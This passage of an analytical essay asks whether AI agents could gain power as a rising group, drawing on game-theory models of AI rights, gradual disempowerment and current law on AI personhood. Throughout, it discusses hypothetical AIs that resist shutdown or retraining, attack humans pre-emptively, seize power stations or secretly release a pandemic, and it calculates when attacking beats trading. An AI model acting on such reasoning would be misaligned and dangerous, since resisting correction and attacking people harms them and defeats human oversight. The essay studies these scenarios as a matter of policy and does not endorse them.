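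The rising-group model requires four steps in order. A group's resources grow, the group demands new rules, rulers concede them, and the rules secure what the group has won.

| Link | English merchants and landowners | AI agents in 2026 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources grow | They owned the wealth that trade and land brought them | They handle more money and do more work, but in other people's names | Fails on ownership |
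| The group demands | They demanded limits on taxes and on the king | Some express political opinions when asked, and the agents of July 2026 wanted only a pass mark | Fails so far |
| Rulers concede | The crown gave up powers after losing two conflicts | Owners can replace agents that refuse, and it was human users who made OpenAI restore GPT-4o | Fails so far |
| Rules lock in the gain | Parliament kept control of taxation | They have no legal rights that could protect a gain | Unknown |

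The links need not come in this order. The political scientist Andrea Campbell has argued that Social Security, the American public pension, helped turn older Americans into one of the country's most active groups of voters by giving them income, free time and something to defend. If people, for their own reasons, gave AIs property, a group with demands might likewise form afterwards.

### Landowners overtaken by industry

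The AI researcher Matthew Barnett expects AIs to gain on humans roughly as industry gained on the landed aristocracy, a comparison he takes from the writer Beren. Beren points out that a small class of landowners dominated almost all societies before the Industrial Revolution. They owned nearly all the capital, ran politics and lived on rents. Beren suggests that humans could become a similar aristocracy, supported by a highly productive population of AIs. But within one or two centuries, industry had reduced the landed aristocracy to a minor force.

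Barnett accepts that humans might lose their dominance in the same way, but he distinguishes the fate of a class from that of its members. Many landowners invested in industry and prospered while their class declined, because most industrial wealth was newly created rather than taken from them. He calls the equivalent for humans "peaceful disempowerment", in which they would have a much smaller share of wealth, prestige and decisions but would live better than before. The term excludes a future in which AIs steal people's wealth or subvert the law until people have no rights.

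British landowners lost ground in two ways, and only the first fits the rising-group model. In the 1840s manufacturers and their workers campaigned through the Anti-Corn Law League against tariffs on imported grain, and in 1846 a parliament full of landowners repealed them. The second loss came after 1870, when railways and steamships brought cheap wheat from the American prairies. British wheat prices more than halved between 1877 and 1894, and rents fell with them. The aristocracy was poorer by the time the House of Lords lost its veto over legislation in 1911, though prairie farmers had not been trying to weaken the Lords. Humans could also lose ground in either way.

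A reader of Barnett's post asked where the AIs would get their money. Industrialists and workers gained on the landowners by earning profits and wages, whereas AIs would probably earn little more than it cost to run them, and humans start with all the wealth. Barnett describes several ways an AI might come to act for itself. An AI that serves a billionaire, for instance, might keep pursuing what it takes to be his wishes after he dies, and resist anyone who tried to take it over. It might then control a fortune, but the law would give the money to his heirs.

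### The game between humans and AIs

Barnett also has a practical reason for giving AIs legal freedoms. An AI that can pursue its goals openly has less reason to deceive or rebel. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model a version of this argument as a game. They consider future AIs that can plan strategically, have moderate power, and have goals that partly conflict with ours. People could not reliably control such AIs, but the AIs could not be sure of winning a war without heavy losses either.

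Under current law a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. If the AI shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company will want the replacement. The AI can foresee this, and knows that the police and perhaps the army would help the company. So it has reason to attack the company and others before anyone shuts it down. Everyone therefore shares the risk of a replacement that benefits the company.

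Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack or leave the other alone. An attack here means an attempt to disable the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. They choose these payoffs for illustration:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
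| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or keeps the peace (5,000 instead of 3,000). Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would give them 3,000 each. Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect people to destroy them.

Whether a right not to be deleted would prevent conflict depends on the payoffs. Suppose the right made humans treat AIs better, so that AIs got 1,500 and humans 3,500 when humans exploited AIs and the AIs obeyed. AIs would then prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000 to them, and humans would prefer exploiting AIs to leaving them alone, which would give humans 3,000. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving them at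 most 2,999. They would do better to leave AIs alone, and the AIs would then do best by attacking. AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would honor the right, since every gain to AIs under it is a loss to humans.

### Why contracts might keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, as companies can. In their example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 from an honest sale. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so neither trusts the other, no sale takes place and each gets 1. If a court makes cheats pay compensation and costs, cheating leaves each side with 2, so both prefer an honest sale.

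Courts could enforce small deals between the two sides. They could not enforce a promise by either side not to destroy the other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, then make more deals like it. Each deal would leave both sides slightly richer, and an attack would end the series. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

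This requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs became better than humans at everything. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300. In the same way, an AI that wanted only to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its computers, because using chips to control repair robots would leave fewer for finding primes. But if the AI were short of electricity instead of chips, people would be using what it needed most, and it would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve.

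A critic of Barnett objected that legal trade doesn't remove the temptation to break the law as well. An AI that owned property might get even more of what it wanted by also secretly starting a pandemic. Suppose an AI owns 100 and could double this by releasing a disease, with a 40% chance that someone catches it and takes everything. On average it would end up with 120, which is more than the 100 it already has. Barnett replied that cheating usually fails because societies learn to punish it. Salib and Goldstein want severe penalties, but nobody can take more from this AI than its 100 and its future trade. If its future trade were worth little, the authorities would have to catch it more than half the time to deter it.

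### How much trade would be enough

Salib and Goldstein ignore that people usually value a gain less if it comes later. They say that accounting for this would generally just require more deals, but that is true only if each deal is worth only slightly less than the one before. If each is worth a fraction *d* less, an endless series is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. With one deal a day, a side that valued next year's gains at less than about 80% of this year's would do better to attack, however long trade might last. Salib and Goldstein could fairly reply that there would be billions of deals and that the deals would grow with the economy.

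The end of trade must also be uncertain. If both sides knew that people would have nothing left to sell after 2050, the last deal would be worth only 3 to each, and each would rather attack first. Each side would expect this and want to attack before the other did, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier deal, back to the present.

Even if endless trade is worth more than an attack, the two sides may still fight, because each does best to attack if it expects the other to. Suppose trade is worth *V* to each side, and one side thinks the other will keep the peace with probability *p*. Keeping the peace is worth *pV* and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Peace is better only if

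*p* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

If trade is worth 5,001, each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will trade. At 6,000 it must be more than 50% sure, and at 10,000 about 17%. So trade would have to be worth considerably more than an attack before two sides that were unsure of each other could risk it. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting rights early, before AIs are dangerous, partly because making this sacrifice would show AIs that humans intended to trade.

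### If the AI player is really many

Salib and Goldstein model AIs as one player, the way theorists of war treat a country as one player. They argue in a footnote that copies with identical goals that can coordinate behave like a single decision-maker. They also think the first system of this kind might attract so much investment that it would have no rivals. But the agents of July 2026 interfered with each other even though nearly all of them were copies.

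Division among AIs could make conflict less likely in some ways and more likely in others. A single version of a model might have no chance of winning the 5,000 alone, and if many joined in, they would have to share it and risk being expelled by their partners afterwards. But peace requires all of them to refrain. If ten separate AIs each had a 5% chance of attacking in a given year, independently of each other, the chance of a peaceful year would be about 60%. If people couldn't tell which AI had attacked and would shut them all down, the other nine would have reason to attack first.

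Many AIs would also compete for work, and Shulman expects competition among copies to push wages down to the cost of the hardware. A single AI could hold out for half the gain from each deal, but one with rival copies that would do the same job for slightly less could not. If its gain from a deal fell from 3 to 0.03, it would take about 167,000 deals instead of 1,667 to make peace worth more than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves because coordinated copies could outnumber people and weaken the incentives for peace.

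The law would also have to specify which AI owned the money. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights and the computers it needs, and that nobody should be able to take these away, any more than they can take away a person's right to bodily integrity. Such rights would protect AIs from each other as well as from people. Ownership would be simple enough for one AI with one set of weights, but if an airline and a bank each ran thousands of instances on the same weights, all the instances would have to share ownership, though they worked for different principals and might want different things. Instances that never meet and run for less than an hour would find it hard to agree how to spend the money. The A-corp, which Salib and Goldstein proposed with Arbel, partly avoids the problem by giving the property to a company.

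### How this differs from a franchise won by threat

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the poor are briefly strong and expect to be weak again, so they exchange their temporary power for votes. AIs, by contrast, would be weak now and probably stronger later. Humans would therefore have reason to want a lasting settlement while they still had the advantage, and AIs' promises would be hard to believe. An AI that found trade profitable this year might find conquest easy in ten years. Salib and Goldstein recognise that the stronger side may prefer to attack before the other catches up, as Sparta is supposed to have done with Athens. They answer that trade makes both sides richer, and that duties not to increase their own power could stop AIs from becoming too strong for the bargain to hold.

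Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AIs should also have votes. If votes mostly decide how to divide a fixed amount, giving them to AIs would do little for peace. But AIs might need votes to protect their property, for instance from ruinous taxes. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants have secure property in many countries where they can't vote, because governments would lose the benefits of trade by taxing them too heavily. But governments sometimes destroy profitable trade anyway. California's Alien Land Law of 1913 barred Japanese immigrants, who could not become citizens, from owning farmland, although they grew much of the state's fruit and vegetables. Salib and Goldstein's own footnotes mention Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants, who had no vote to stop it, and foreigners became reluctant to trade there.

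The two theories differ about what makes a concession last. Acemoglu and Robinson think the new group must gain control of later decisions, while Salib and Goldstein rely mainly on each side having more to lose by ending the arrangement. The AIs in their game need not feel that they belong together or even ask for rights. People with foresight could pass the law without being asked. But the AIs must be able to do serious damage, or the owners would have no reason to give anything up.

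### Losing control without any demand

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a change that doesn't require even this threat. People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because each comes to need them less. Firms replace workers with AI systems and then let those systems make business decisions. AI-generated material becomes a growing part of culture and may exploit people's weaknesses. Governments rely on AI to administer and police, and pay less attention to citizens. Eventually institutions stop serving people, who by then can't reverse the change.

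Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. An airline that lets agents choose its suppliers saves money, and a ministry that lets them process applications gets through its backlog. The agents don't need goals of their own or loyalty to other AIs, and they may obey their instructions perfectly. This outcome is therefore possible even if AI agents could not be a rising group.

The argument depends on how much of ordinary people's influence comes from others needing them. Sweden's suffrage campaigners used the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle", which appealed to the state's need for soldiers. Workers could strike because factories needed them. A government with automated factories and police would need neither, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers are less likely to make concessions when repression costs them less. But Norway stayed democratic after becoming rich from oil,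 which needed few workers. It had strong parties, courts and a free press before the first major oil discovery in 1969. If existing rules can keep officials responsible to voters whose labour they don't need, people might lose their economic importance but keep their political rights.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out politics. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, as well as Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. He says both accounts describe how one failure makes the next more likely, but leave little room for people to notice and resist. He points to the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. Today's displaced workers are often highly skilled, which may help them organise.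 In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly over AI and demanded rules to protect its members.

Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to remain passive, but he doesn't give good reasons to expect that they would win. The British government used thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing rioters did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whom Jedlička cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on their former scale. But farmers could fall back on cheap labour, whereas a firm that gave up AI while its rivals kept it might go bankrupt. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-equipped security forces to contain a revolt. Jedlička also accepts that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before any eruption.

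He uses "social singularity" to mean a sharp break in social life that people cause by expecting a technological breakthrough. Customers who believe their bank will fail withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Expecting machines to take over might similarly affect whether they do. People might restrict the machines, which might prevent the takeover, or they might think it inevitable and stop resisting.

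### People who side with AI

Jedlička also expects a group to form around AI, but one made up of people. Workers at AI companies, service firms and data centres would depend on the industry's growth for their livelihoods. Together with its entrepreneurs, they could become a powerful bloc, which he calls "AI-loyalists". People who had lost jobs or independence to AI might organise against them.

Such a bloc would meet several conditions that AI agents do not. Its members would be easy to count and would have property, votes and years to organise. But they might not want what AI agents want. A cloud company benefits from cheap electricity and light regulation, but not from a law that lets the agents it hosts leave or own their weights. The loyalists might win many laws that favour the AI industry while opposing any rights for AIs themselves.

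Other people become attached to AI systems that keep them company. Jedlička cites a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. Such users might want a law against abruptly retiring a companion, and companies would probably resist it. So even people who support AI could disagree about new rules.

The existing campaigns for AI rights are small and run by people. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, co-founded the United Foundation of AI Rights after conversations with a chatbot called Maya. When the *Guardian* reported on it in August 2025, the foundation described itself as led by AIs and counted three humans and seven AIs as members. Its aims include protecting AIs from deletion and forced obedience. The AIs' membership is weak evidence of what they independently want, since a chatbot usually plays the role its user gives it, and Samadi could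 start or end the conversations.

Academic work on AI welfare is more cautious. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, recommends that companies acknowledge that some AI systems might soon matter morally, assess their systems for signs of this, and prepare suitable policies. It doesn't recommend giving AI systems votes or property. Salib and Goldstein think campaigns that rely on compassion will struggle, because people have accepted factory farming even though they know animals suffer. They appeal to human safety instead.

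Safety is also the main argument against giving AIs legal status. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern AI, told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that giving legal status to the most advanced AIs would be like giving citizenship to hostile extraterrestrials. He wants people to remain able to switch them off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to reconcile AI rights with that ability through due process and the balancing of one right against another. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that an AI, unlike a person, may suffer no permanent harm if someone takes it offline for a while, which makes the conflict look smaller. But an AI with an urgent goal might still resist, as the rebooking agent would if someone took it offline at ten o'clock when its deadline was midnight.

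### What the law says now

AI systems are property under current law and have no legal rights or duties. Courts have mostly refused them even symbolic recognition. The American inventor Stephen Thaler applied for patents in many countries, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. South Africa, which doesn't examine applications in detail, granted one in 2021, but American and British courts held that an inventor must be human.

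In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea, partly because it could let manufacturers escape liability. The Commission didn't adopt the proposal, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

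Several American states have gone further and ruled out personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognise the personhood of AI, along with that of land, bodies of water, plants, animals, weather and astronomical objects. Such lists suggest that the legislators were at least as worried about campaigns to give rights to rivers and animals as about AI. They acted before any AI system could demand anything, so these laws look more like Jedlička's picture of a society that reacts in advance than like a ruler's response to a threat.

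A ban on personhood doesn't necessarily keep AI systems from controlling property. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that, under some American statutes, a person could set up a limited liability company, write rules that leave its decisions to a computer program, and then withdraw. The company would be a legal person run by the program. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this. In 2025 Ohio legislators introduced a bill that would close this route as well, by forbidding AI systems to manage companies. It would declare them nonsentient and forbid them to own property or marry.
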